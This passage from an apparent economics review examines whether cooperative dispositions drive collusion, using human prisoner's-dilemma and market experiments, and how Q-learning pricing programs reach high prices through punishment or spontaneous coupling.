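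Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, observed both effects in the same people. They recruited 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, they earned 40 points each, and if both defected, they earned 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another, and when a game ended everyone got a new partner. Half of the students played this standard game. For the other half, each defection also sent 25 points to the student organization, which looks after student welfare and campus life, so two players who cooperated deprived it of 50 points a round.

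In the standard game, selfish players can sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 0.40, well below the 0.75 in the experiment. Caring about the organization makes cheating more attractive, and it makes mutual defection a weaker punishment because the organization benefits. A player who values a point for the organization at more than a fifth of a point of their own cannot sustain cooperation with grim trigger.

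At first the students behaved as though they cared about the organization. In the opening round of their first game, 35 percent cooperated when it hurt the organization and 55 percent when it hurt nobody. But the gap closed within about ten games and then reversed. Over all rounds of the 31 games that Johnsen and Kvaløy analysed, the cooperation rate was 48 percent when cooperating hurt the organization and 37 percent when it didn't. In the last eleven games, after adjusting for the players' characteristics, the rate was 21 percentage points higher when the organization was hurt. Pairs also cooperated without a break for a larger share of each game when it did harm.

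Johnsen and Kvaløy explain the reversal with a theory by Malmendier and Schmidt, in which you care more about another person when they treat you better than you expected. Players who think their partner may care about the organization expect the partner to defect. If the partner cooperates anyway, they value the partner more. In terms of the model, harm to outsiders can raise λ between the people who inflict it. Johnsen and Kvaløy see a parallel in the lysine cartel, whose members fixed the world price of an animal feed additive. One member said on tape, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

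This result is uncertain. The students played in six sessions of 20 people, three for each version of the game, and were repeatedly matched with new partners from their own session. If one session happened to settle into cooperation, that could account for part of the gap. The statistical tests account for each person making many choices, but not for people in the same session influencing one another. The overall difference between 48 and 37 percent was also only marginally significant before Johnsen and Kvaløy adjusted for the players' characteristics. The fall in cooperation at the very start is easier to interpret, because the students had not yet influenced each other.

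Harm reduced collusion in both the single game of Haucap and colleagues and the repeated game of Cotten and colleagues, so the difference between single and repeated games doesn't alone explain the four experiments' mixed results. Players' expectations don't fully explain them either. Engel and Zhurakhovska found that harm encouraged cooperation once they controlled for what players expected, but Haucap and colleagues included a similar control and still found that women colluded less. The kind of victim may matter. Cotten and colleagues used a person who went without earnings, while the victim in Stavanger was an organization that missed out on small donations. However, none of the four experiments varied only the victim.

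The size of the harm doesn't explain the disagreement. In Stavanger, two players who cooperated gained 30 points together, while the organization lost 50. In the experiment of Haucap and colleagues, two sellers who colluded gained €8 together and cost the consumer only €3, so collusion raised the group's total earnings from €26 to €31. Participants who wanted the largest total for everyone should have chosen the high price, yet they were less likely to choose it when it harmed the consumer. Their reluctance looks more like an aversion to profiting at someone's expense than concern for consumer surplus. Monopoly pricing does far more damage relative to what the sellers gain. In the quantity-setting market, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price earns the two sellers 4 more and costs buyers 14.

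## Do prosocial people collude more?

Few researchers have measured people's cooperative dispositions and then watched the same people as sellers in a market. Engel and Ockenfels (2020), in *Maverick*, knew of no earlier experiment that tried to use sellers' social preferences to explain the outcome of an oligopoly. Most of the other evidence comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation hurts nobody outside the pair.

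### An aggressive newcomer

Competition authorities already assume that some sellers are more combative than others. American merger guidelines call an unusually disruptive competitor a maverick, and regulators try to stop rivals from buying such firms. For example, tele.ring had spent three years undercutting the market, and the European Commission let T-Mobile Austria take it over only after the two agreed to sell major tele.ring assets to an independent competitor.

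Engel and Ockenfels tested whether personality alone could turn a seller into a maverick. A few days before the market opened, participants made 32 choices between two ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger. One choice was between 354 units each and a split of 397 for themselves and 304 for the stranger. Participants who always took the larger amount for themselves scored zero (selfish), those who gave up money to help the stranger scored above zero (prosocial), and those who gave up money to widen their own lead scored below zero (rivalistic). Of the 88 people with a score, 49 were prosocial, 27 were selfish and 12 were rivalistic.

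The participants then formed 31 markets of three sellers. Production cost nothing, and the price was 100 minus total output. Two people sold for ten rounds while the third watched, and then all three sold for ten more. The third sellers were the nine most rivalistic participants, eleven selfish ones and the eleven most prosocial. The first two sellers didn't know how the experimenters had picked the third.

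On average, the newcomer's disposition made no difference. Output stayed close to the one-round Nash quantities, which are 33 units each with two sellers and 25 each with three. In theory, any difference in such a market should be small. If a newcomer values a one-unit lead over its rivals as much as one unit of profit, and the incumbents are selfish, the equilibrium price falls only from 25 to 22.

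A difference between types of newcomer appeared when Engel and Ockenfels took into account how each pair had behaved before the third seller arrived. If the pair had colluded perfectly, selling 25 units each at the monopoly price of 50, the estimates imply an average price of about 45 after a prosocial newcomer joined, but about 34 after a rivalistic or selfish one did. If the incumbents had already been selling more than 31 units each, a rivalistic newcomer no longer made the market more competitive than a prosocial one did. For selfish newcomers, the threshold was 36 units.

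Rivalistic and selfish newcomers thus had almost the same effect on a collusive market, while prosocial newcomers mostly left the high price alone. A selfish newcomer doesn't need any wish to win, since it earns more by selling a lot while the incumbents hold back. However, Engel and Ockenfels report that output fell below what the earlier trend predicted only when the newcomers were rivalistic, and they interpret this as incumbents giving way. That result is statistically significant only when the final round is excluded.

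These results come from 31 markets, in which the average pair of sellers was not colluding before the third seller came. The simplest comparison, of average outputs, showed no difference. The experiment is still the closest there is to a direct test. It suggests that a prosocial seller is less likely to break up existing collusion, but it doesn't show that prosocial sellers start it.

### Generosity and cooperation

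Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, compared people's generosity with how they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their 278 participants were mainly undergraduates in the Boston area. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. The computer reversed one move in eight at random, and the partner couldn't tell a reversed move from a deliberate one.

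With these errors, selfish players cannot sustain any cooperation when the benefit is 3 units, but they can at the three higher benefit levels. After the repeated games, each participant received $6 and could share it with a stranger who would take part later. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

Generosity predicted cooperation only where cooperation made no sense for a selfish player. At the lowest benefit, people who gave nothing cooperated in about 24 percent of rounds, and people who gave something cooperated about 16 percentage points more often. At the higher benefits, people who gave nothing cooperated in about 55 percent of rounds, and the difference shrank to 4 points, small enough that it could easily be chance. People who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely to defect all the time at those benefits. Most participants also said that earning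 the most in the long run was a stronger reason to cooperate than helping their partner, doing the right thing or avoiding upset. Dreber and colleagues conclude that social preferences are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to explain the high cooperation at the higher benefits.

The difference between the two conditions is uncertain. The 4-point estimate has a standard error of 5 points, so it is consistent with an effect of up to about 14 points, nearly as large as the one at the lowest benefit. A direct test of whether generosity mattered more at the lowest benefit was significant only after Dreber and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender. The 72 people who played at that benefit came from only three sessions.

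Another experiment, by Davis and co-authors (2016), also compared people's donations with how they played repeated games. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, describe the evidence from the two studies as mixed. They suspected that the method was the reason, because both studies had let generous and ungenerous people play against each other.

### Sorting people by disposition

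Kölle and colleagues first had 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn play a single prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved before the other. If both cooperated, each earned €15, and if both defected, each earned €10. If only one defected, the defector earned €25 and the cooperator nothing. Each student said what they would do as second mover if the first player cooperated, and if the first player defected. The second mover responds to a known choice and the game is played only once, so someone who answers cooperation with cooperation gives up €10 with no prospect of gaining from it later. Kölle and colleagues called the 44 percent who chose to return cooperation prosocial and the other 56 percent selfish.

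Then they put the students into groups of about ten. Some groups contained only prosocial people, some only selfish people, and some both. Within each group, students played 20 repeated games, each with a new partner. The payoffs were the same as before, so selfish players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.67. In the main experiment the chance was 0.6, and students knew what kind of group they were in. In a second version the chance was still 0.6, but students were not told anything about the groups. In a third, the chance was 0.8. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game.

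| Group | 0.6, students told | 0.6, students not told | 0.8, students told |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prosocial | 72% | 68% | 85% |
| Mixed | 35% | 46% | 67% |
| All selfish | 18% | 22% | 40% |

Prosocial groups cooperated at least twice as often as selfish ones in every version. The gap at 0.8 matters most for collusion because there, as among patient sellers, cooperation is an equilibrium for selfish players, yet selfish groups mostly failed to reach it. The gap persisted when Kölle and colleagues extended the main experiment to 40 games. In the last 20, prosocial groups still opened with cooperation 61 percent of the time, against 22 percent for selfish groups. Intelligence doesn't explain the gap, since the two types did equally well on a reasoning test.

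Few of the prosocial students were kind regardless of what their partner did. In the prosocial groups of the main experiment, about 60 percent of play fitted tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, or grim trigger. Only 9 percent fitted unconditional cooperation. In the first part of the experiment, 44 percent cooperated as second mover after the other player had cooperated, but only 7 percent did after the other had defected. Cooperating cost the second mover €10 and gave the other player €15 in both cases, so anyone who put a fixed weight λ of more than two thirds on the other's payoff should have cooperated in both. These students' regard for a partner depends on how the partner treats them, much as in the theory that Johnsen and Kvaløy used to explain why harm to outsiders can bring two players closer together.

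The label "selfish" also includes people whose λ is well above zero. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would keep the €25 and count as selfish here, but a λ of only 0.14 is enough to stop a seller from undercutting in the two-price market at the start. We therefore can't attribute all of the 40 percent cooperation in selfish groups to calculation.

### Why mixed groups can hide the effect

A small calculation with the same payoffs shows how disposition can matter a great deal without showing up as a correlation. Suppose everyone either plays grim trigger or always defects, and a prosocial player dislikes exploiting a cooperator just enough that the €25 feels like €15. Whether cooperation is worth trying then depends on how likely the partner is to play grim trigger.

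When the chance of another round is 0.6, a selfish player should defect whatever they expect their partner to do. A prosocial player should cooperate only if they are at least 57 percent sure their partner will. In a group that is half prosocial, a prosocial player can't be that sure even if every other prosocial player cooperates, so both types defect. When the chance of another round is 0.8, a prosocial player needs to be only 33 percent sure and a selfish player 50 percent. The prosocial players in the same group now have good reason to cooperate. If they do, the selfish players also do better by cooperating once they expect a few other selfish players to cooperate.

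In either case, a researcher who compared the two types within the mixed group would see them behave alike and might conclude that disposition didn't matter. But when the types are in separate groups, the prosocial group can cooperate at 0.6 and the selfish group can't. At 0.8 both can, but the prosocial group needs less confidence to start.

The results loosely follow this pattern. Mixed groups behaved more like selfish groups at 0.6 and more like prosocial groups at 0.8. Among mixed groups whose members knew nothing about the group's make-up, those with more prosocial members tended to cooperate more (correlation 0.41), but there were too few groups to rule out chance.

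Sorting may not fully explain why Kölle and colleagues found a large effect and Dreber and colleagues a small one, because the two teams also measured different things. Dreber and colleagues used a dictator game, which measures generosity towards a stranger who has done nothing, while Kölle and colleagues measured whether students answered cooperation with cooperation in nearly the same game that they went on to play. A measure of reciprocity so close to the outcome should predict it better, but it is weaker evidence about whether a generally kind person would collude.

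Markets don't usually sort sellers by disposition either. If sellers came at random from a population that is 44 percent prosocial, both sellers would be prosocial in 19 percent of duopolies, and all four would be in 4 percent of four-seller markets. Most prosocial sellers would face at least one rival who might exploit them. The newcomers in the maverick experiment show how such a rival can affect a market where sellers have been colluding.

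### How often ordinary people collude

Most market experiments don't measure disposition, but they do show how people behave when they aren't selected for it. *Tacit Collusion* (Engel, 2015) combined 657 experimental conditions from 140 papers. On average, sellers ended up about halfway between the fully competitive outcome and the monopoly outcome. Markets with two sellers went 56 percent of the way to monopoly, those with three went 44 percent, and those with four went 30 percent.

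These figures overstate how much people collude, because Engel's scale starts lower than the collusion index. It starts where the market clears as if no seller could influence the price, while the index starts at the Nash outcome. In the quantity-setting market of the previous section, cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 7, so selfish sellers who charge the one-round Nash price of 5 would score 67 percent on Engel's scale. Engel illustrates the scale with an early experiment by Fouraker and Siegel, in which three sellers would produce 60 units in total at the competitive extreme, 45 in the Nash equilibrium and 30 under monopoly. They produced 48.1 on average, which counts as 40 percent collusion even though they competed harder than selfish sellers should in a single round.

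Whether a market seems collusive can depend on which outcome is scored as zero. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) had 18 pairs of people choose quantities for 20 rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper, these pairs score 0.63 on a scale like Engel's but −0.10 on one that sets the Nash outcome at zero. Individual choices varied widely. In about 5 of the 20 rounds, a typical seller's output was closer to the monopoly quantity than to the Nash quantity, and the same was true in markets with four sellers. So ordinary people do try to hold back output, but others in the same markets produce enough to offset it.

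Engel also found that collusion was 33 points lower when some of the competitors were computers that played the equilibrium strategy. This fits the behavior of the prosocial students, who cooperated only if their partner did. It would also fit selfish sellers who saw no point in signalling to a computer.

### From dilemmas to markets

None of the experiments that measured disposition had real buyers. Even the maverick experiment, which had a market, used a formula in place of buyers. A prosocial seller could be kind only to rivals, so the results are evidence about λ, regard for rivals, but not about γ, regard for buyers.

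People who reciprocate a rival's restraint may also care about the customers who pay higher prices as a result. Engel found 22 points less collusion when the buyers were human participants instead of a computer program, although the difference is only marginally significant once he allows for similarities between conditions in the same paper. The reason may be concern for the buyers, or it may be that human buyers can refuse a bad offer or, in some experiments, haggle. The human consumers in Cotten and colleagues' study were passive and could do neither, yet sellers still colluded less. Because these results only compare markets with and without human buyers, they don't show whether prosocial sellers were the ones who held back. Testing that would take an experiment that sorts sellers by disposition and then gives them human buyers.

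The reciprocity should carry over to markets, since collusion requires sellers to answer restraint with restraint and price cuts with price cuts, but it is harder to say how strong it would be there. Engel left out 41 papers that tested games without a market setting, partly because he and Rand had found that people cooperate significantly less when they learn that they are competing in a market. The instructions for the sorted groups described an abstract game, so their cooperation rates are probably higher than the same students would have reached as sellers.

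Firms also rarely let one person set prices. In Engel's data, sellers that decided as a group colluded 21 points less than individuals. Managers of real firms colluded 21 points more than other participants, but that difference could be due to chance once Engel again allows for some conditions coming from the same paper. If a firm decides by committee, or promotes people because they like to beat competitors, the average student's disposition is a poor guide to how it will price.

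## How do profit-seeking learning programs arrive at high prices?

Researchers write a pricing program's objective themselves, so they know exactly how much weight it gives a rival's profit, whereas they can only estimate this for a person. If programs that maximize only their own profit learn to reward restraint and punish price cuts, collusion does not require a cooperative disposition.

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Watkins proposed in 1989. Calvano and colleagues chose it because it is popular with computer scientists, has few settings, and shares its basic design with the programs that reached superhuman strength at Go. Plain Q-learning learns slowly, so firms are unlikely to set prices with it. The simulations therefore test what pursuing profit can lead to, not how any particular firm's software behaves.

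### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates. In Calvano and colleagues' market, each row stands for the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round, and each column stands for a price the program could charge now. The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so the table has 225 rows and 15 columns, for a total of 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the profit the program will earn from now on, with later profit discounted, if it charges the column's price after the row's pair of prices and then charges the best price it knows of in every later round.

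The program starts without any knowledge of demand or of its rival's strategy. After each round it revises one entry, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × highest entry in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest evidence, and δ is the discount factor. The formula includes neither the rival's profit, which the program doesn't observe, nor the buyers' gains, so the weights λ and γ used earlier are both zero.

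An example with invented entries shows how such a program can learn not to undercut. Suppose that both sellers charged 1.78 in the previous round (1.7765 before rounding), which gives a collusion index of 0.87. Each earns 0.3223 per round at that price. With δ at 0.95, earning this forever is worth 0.3223 / 0.05, or 6.45, so let 6.45 be the entry for charging 1.78 again. Let the entry for cutting the price to 1.62 be 6.50. The program picks the higher entry and undercuts. It earns 0.3535 this round, but it is now in a situation where low prices have usually followed, and the highest entry there is only 6.20. If the learning rate is 0.15, the entry for undercutting becomes

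0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.3535 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.46

The entry is still above 6.45, so the program will undercut again the next time both sellers have charged 1.78. If the same thing happens, the entry falls to 6.43, and the program switches to keeping its price at 1.78. As with grim trigger, it keeps the price because undercutting costs more later than it earns now, but the program doesn't model its rival and has only recorded what tended to follow.

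A program that always charged the price with the highest entry would learn nothing about the others, so it must sometimes choose at random. Calvano and colleagues set the probability of a random choice in round t at e^(−βt), where a larger β makes random choices fade faster. In their main example β is 0.000004, so the program always chooses at random at first, 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds, and 2 percent of the time after a million. Random choices alone revise each entry about 20 times.

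Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learning program will find the best strategy under certain conditions, one of which is that its surroundings follow fixed rules. The proof doesn't cover two programs that learn at once, because each changes the other's surroundings as it learns. Researchers therefore have to run simulations to find out whether such programs settle on stable prices, and how high those prices are.

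### Where the programs settle

Calvano and colleagues tried 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25, combined each with 100 rates at which exploration faded, and ran 1,000 sessions for every combination. A session ended once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached that point, taking about 400,000 rounds with the least exploration and several million with the most. If a round lasted five minutes, 400,000 rounds would take almost four years. Den Boer and colleagues object that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

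The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. In the main example, with a learning rate of 0.15, it was 0.85. Both programs settled on constant prices in 64 percent of that example's sessions, though they charged the same price in only 28 percent of the sessions. In the other 36 percent, they cycled, usually between two pairs of prices.

High profits might still come from programs failing to learn their best strategies. To check this, Calvano and colleagues worked out the best reply to each program's final strategy and compared it with the strategy its rival was actually using. In about half of the sessions in the main example, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy. On average, a program lost only 0.2 percent of its discounted profit by not playing the best reply.

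The index was also 0.85 in the half of the sessions in which neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy. Undercutting would have raised a program's profit at first in those sessions, as it does at any price well above the competitive one, so the rival's later prices must have made it unprofitable overall.

The programs were less reliable in situations that never arose once their prices had settled. They very rarely played best replies in all of these situations, so some of their threats were not fully credible in the sense theorists require. On average, however, these mistakes reduced discounted profit by less than 2 percent.

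### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues also tested the punishment directly. After two programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. From the next round on, both programs followed the strategies they had learned.

The table shows average results from sessions in which both programs had settled on a price of 1.78. The prices in the second and third columns follow from the percentage changes that Calvano and colleagues report.

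| Forced price | Rival's price in the next round | Undercutter's price in the next round | Effect on undercutter's discounted profit | Share of cuts that did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.56 | −4% | 99% |
| 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 | −3% | 96% |
| 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.58 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |

The rival cut its price to about 1.55 however large the forced cut was. After the smallest forced cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs' prices dropped much further before they recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if the prices were only drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance. The undercutter also lowered its own price further in the round after the forced cut, even though its rival had still been charging 1.78 the round before, because its table already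 reflected the low prices that were coming.

Prices then climbed back gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven rounds. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger. While programs are still exploring, one will eventually cut its price at random, and two programs using grim trigger would then be stuck at low prices until further random choices freed them, so strategies that restart cooperation do better. In 92 percent of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible situations.

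The rival's first reply would not pass Dorner's stricter test, under which punishment is strong evidence only if it reduces the punisher's short-run profit. When the undercutter charges about 1.55, the rival earns 0.25 by matching that price and would earn only 0.20 by staying at 1.78, so lowering its price is in its immediate interest. The later return to higher prices is harder to explain this way, because each program then charges more than the price that would maximize its profit in that round alone.

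Across different learning rates and speeds of exploration, the programs tended to earn more in normal times where the rival responded to a forced price cut with a sharper cut of its own (correlation 0.76). This further supports the idea that punishment helps keep prices high, since there would otherwise be little reason to expect such a correlation.

The index fell close to its minimum when the programs had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profit (a low discount factor), because punishment could not work under either condition. It rose slightly again when the discount factor was below 0.35, which the theory of collusion doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues think this is a side effect of the update rule, because a lower discount factor makes the program give more weight to new information, which can disrupt learning.

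These checks set the study apart from earlier work. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learning firms that choose quantities generally learn to collude, though usually not fully. They presented Q-learning as one of the few models that can explain collusion between firms that cannot punish each other, so high profits in that setting can't be evidence of punishment.

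### More sellers and unequal costs

The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Because competitive profit is lower with more sellers, four programs earned about 82 percent more than they would have under competition, while two earned about 44 percent more. Incomplete learning may explain part of the fall in the index. The table grows to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and over 750,000 with four, but the programs explored no more than before. When Calvano and colleagues had three programs explore more and learn more gradually, the index rose to about 0.75.

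Economists usually expect differences between sellers to make collusion harder, since the sellers must settle how to share the profit as well as how high to set prices. The programs still colluded fairly well when their costs differed. The index was 0.76 when one seller's cost was half the other's and 0.71 when it was a quarter.

The less efficient seller gained more than the efficient one, relative to what each would have earned under competition. Maximizing the combined profit would have required the efficient seller to expand and the other to shrink, and the programs had no way to compensate the one that shrank. They settled on prices that yielded less than the maximum combined profit and favoured the less efficient seller. The efficient seller's program gave no weight to the other's profit, although an observer could mistake the result for generosity.

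### Fluctuating demand and hidden prices

In the basic simulation, demand never changes and each program sees its rival's last price. Calvano and colleagues also let demand vary at random, and the programs set prices without first observing whether it was high or low. The index fell to 0.80 with moderate fluctuations and 0.70 with larger ones. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that programs that can observe demand also keep their prices high and, if they give heavy weight to future profits, punish price cuts.

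When a rival repeatedly entered and left the market at random, the average index fell further, to below 0.60. Punishments were mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable fraction of cases. All the programs played best replies in fewer than a tenth of sessions. Prices were still well above the competitive level, but there is much less evidence here that punishment kept them there.

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, relaxed the other assumption by adapting Green and Porter's market, where firms can't tell a rival's cheating from weak demand. Given enough time, Q-learning programs learned to collude in this market too. Low prices set off price wars whether the cause was cheating or weak demand, as Green and Porter's theory predicts. In that theory, a price war lasts a fixed number of rounds, but the programs' price wars were harshest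 at the start and then faded.

Green and Porter doubted that firms would arrive at such a complicated scheme without an explicit agreement. The programs arrived at a version of it without communicating or being instructed to collude. This shows that neither an agreement nor an understanding of the scheme is necessary, though it doesn't show that human managers could do the same.

Fluctuating costs pose a similar problem. A seller that can't see a change in its rival's costs doesn't know whether the rival cut its price because its costs fell or because it wants to take customers. Calvano and colleagues name lasting cost changes of this kind as a possible obstacle to collusion, but they did not simulate them.

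### Taking turns

Real sellers may rarely reset their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) studied Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and buyers choose the cheaper one. The number of units sold is 1 minus the lower price, and the sellers split sales equally if their prices are the same. If both charge the monopoly price of 0.50, each earns 0.125 per round.

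A program in this market can punish a rival's price cut without remembering past prices. Each seller's price stays in force while the other takes its turn, so the program can respond to a cut using only the rival's current price. With seven possible prices, the table has only 49 entries.

Klein compared the programs' profits with a competitive benchmark that allows for turn-taking. When patient sellers take turns, prices cycle even in the most competitive equilibrium he considered. The sellers undercut each other step by step until the price reaches the bottom, and then one of them raises it again. Each seller earns an average of about 0.061 per round, roughly half the monopoly profit.

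After 500,000 rounds of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with profits above this benchmark and with neither program able to earn more by changing its strategy. In 241 of these runs, the programs earned the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiralled downward, then returned to the monopoly level a few rounds later. The program that cut its price lost more than it gained.

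Klein's average price seemed to return gradually, as it did for Calvano and colleagues, but in individual runs the price jumped back all at once. The average looked smooth only because the jumps came at different times. Calvano and colleagues checked for the same problem by looking at how individual sessions were spread around the average, and their gradual pattern held up.

The results changed when Klein gave the programs 25 prices to choose from. Almost no runs ended with both programs playing best replies. Prices usually cycled, and average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. Within a run, the same program always made the costly jump back to a high price, and it was not playing a best reply. The other program, which was playing a best reply, undercut it and earned more.

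Such a seller's program has failed to find the strategy that would earn it the most, though the seller might look public-spirited because it repeatedly bears a cost that benefits both. These runs count as collusion if the term means any lasting price above the competitive level, but they are weaker evidence that optimal selfish sellers would collude than the runs with seven prices are.

### Changing partners

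Someone with a cooperative disposition should also cooperate with new partners. Calvano and colleagues tested something close to this by re-pairing programs that had already learned to collude with other partners, with exploration turned off. The average index fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20. Each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival and had no general tendency to keep prices high that worked with others.

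The new pairs kept revising their tables and returned to high prices in less than a tenth of the time the first round of learning had taken, although their profits were somewhat lower than before. Earlier training therefore helped, but the programs still had to relearn high prices with each new partner.

The simulations are a counterexample to the claim that collusion requires a cooperative disposition. In about half of the sessions in Calvano and colleagues' main example, prices were high even though each program was doing as well for itself as it could. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other responded with punishment that almost always made the cut unprofitable. This is collusion by both Harrington's definition and the simpler one based on prices, yet the programs gave no weight to anyone else's profit. They did need memory, patience and a very long time to learn.

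Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, proved that, under simplifying assumptions, two programs can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without the threat of punishment. The programs have no memory of past moves, so neither can retaliate, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

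## Can high prices arise without any threat of punishment?

A program with no memory of past prices sets its next price only by comparing its current estimates of the profit from each option, so it can't threaten to punish a rival. Two such programs still settle on high prices in several settings, mainly because they never learn, or don't retain, how much undercutting would earn.

### How two programs fall into step

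Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) use a market with only two prices to explain how this happens in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and each can charge 0.50 or 2. The number of units sold is 3 minus the lower price. The cheaper seller makes all the sales, or the two split them if their prices are equal. The table shows a seller's profit per round.

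| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 2** | 1 | 0 |
| **Seller charges 0.50** | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Each program keeps an estimate of the profit from each price and always charges the price with the higher estimate. It then revises only that price's estimate, giving no weight to future profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both programs start with estimates of 0.90 for the low price and 0.80 for the high one, and that each revision moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest profit. Both charge the low price, 0.50, and earn 0.625, so their estimates for it fall. After five rounds these reach 0.79, and both programs switch to the high price, 2, in the same round. Each now earns 1, which raises its estimate for the high price towards 1, so neither switches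 again. Undercutting would earn 1.25, but the estimate for the low price stays at 0.79 because it comes from rounds in which both sellers charged that price.

If the programs sometimes explore, they find that undercutting is profitable, but they do it only temporarily. Once one program's estimate for the low price passes its estimate for the high price, it undercuts in every round. Its rival earns nothing at 2 and soon switches to 0.50 as well. Both then earn 0.625, and their estimates for the low price fall. They now rarely charge the high price, so their estimates for it change slowly and still largely reflect rounds in which both charged it. Before long both return to 2.

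The programs explore independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each program's profit depends on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

They also calculate how much exploration would prevent coupling in another prisoner's dilemma. Two players can each put $2 into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money always earns more. If both programs start with the same estimates and revise them in very small steps, they are certain to learn to keep it only if they choose at random in at least this share of rounds:

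1 − √((2 − g) / g)

The necessary share of exploration is 18 percent when g is 1.2 and 67 percent when g is 1.8. Researchers usually set exploration at 10 percent or less. More is necessary at 1.8 because a player who defects on a cooperator gains only 20 cents, earning $3.80 instead of $3.60.

### Learning from prices not charged

With counterfactual updating, the sellers no longer settle at the high price. After each round, the program also calculates what the price it didn't charge would have earned against its rival's price, and updates its estimates for both prices. While both sellers charge 2, the estimate for 2 moves towards 1 and the estimate for 0.50 moves towards 1.25, so the low price eventually has the higher estimate. Once both charge 0.50, the estimate for 0.50 moves towards 0.625 and the estimate for 2 moves towards zero.

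The programs can't then return to the high price. Let G be the estimate for the low price minus the estimate for the high price, and let α be the learning rate. After each round,

new G = (1 − α) × old G + α × (extra profit from the low price)

The extra profit is 0.25 if the rival charged 2 and 0.625 if it charged 0.50. Both are positive, so G eventually becomes positive and stays positive, whatever the rival does. Giving weight to future profit doesn't change this, because a program without memory adds the same amount for future profit to both estimates, and the two amounts cancel.

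Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared the two kinds of updating in a market with 100 possible prices. Each unit costs 2 to make, and buyers take one unit in total from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10, so the monopoly price is 10. Because the possible prices are about 0.10 apart, there are two competitive prices, 2.03 and 2.13. The programs have no memory and give no weight to future profit. Their initial estimates are higher than any profit they could earn, so they try many prices early. The table shows where prices settled in 100 simulations of each kind.

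| Which estimates the program revises | Lowest price | Median price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one for the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| All of them, using exact counterfactual profits | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Those it can correct by knowing that higher prices never sell more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

Prices settled after about 105 rounds when the programs were given the exact profit that each alternative price would have earned, but some simulations took about 4,600 rounds when the programs learned only from the price they charged.

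The programs in the last row work without their rival's price or the demand formula. If such a program sells nothing at 6, it lowers its estimates for 6, 7 and 8, because it would have sold nothing at the higher prices either. A program that learns only from the price it charged would lower only its estimate for 6, and might charge 7 or 8 next.

In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) doubt that real pricing software would ignore this kind of information. They point out that even a simple shopkeeper draws conclusions about other prices from sales at the current one. They expect real programs to fall between the two extremes. They found that markets with five sellers showed little tendency towards high prices, even when the programs learned only from the price they charged. With two sellers, adding random exploration lowered prices only to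 a limited extent.

Asker and colleagues found that when programs using counterfactual updating remembered past prices and valued future profit, their prices stayed above the competitive level, though well below those of programs that learned only from the price they charged. Programs with memory can punish each other, but comparisons with programs that had no memory suggested that punishment accounted for only part of the increase. Programs like those of Calvano and colleagues may therefore charge high prices partly because of what they fail to learn.

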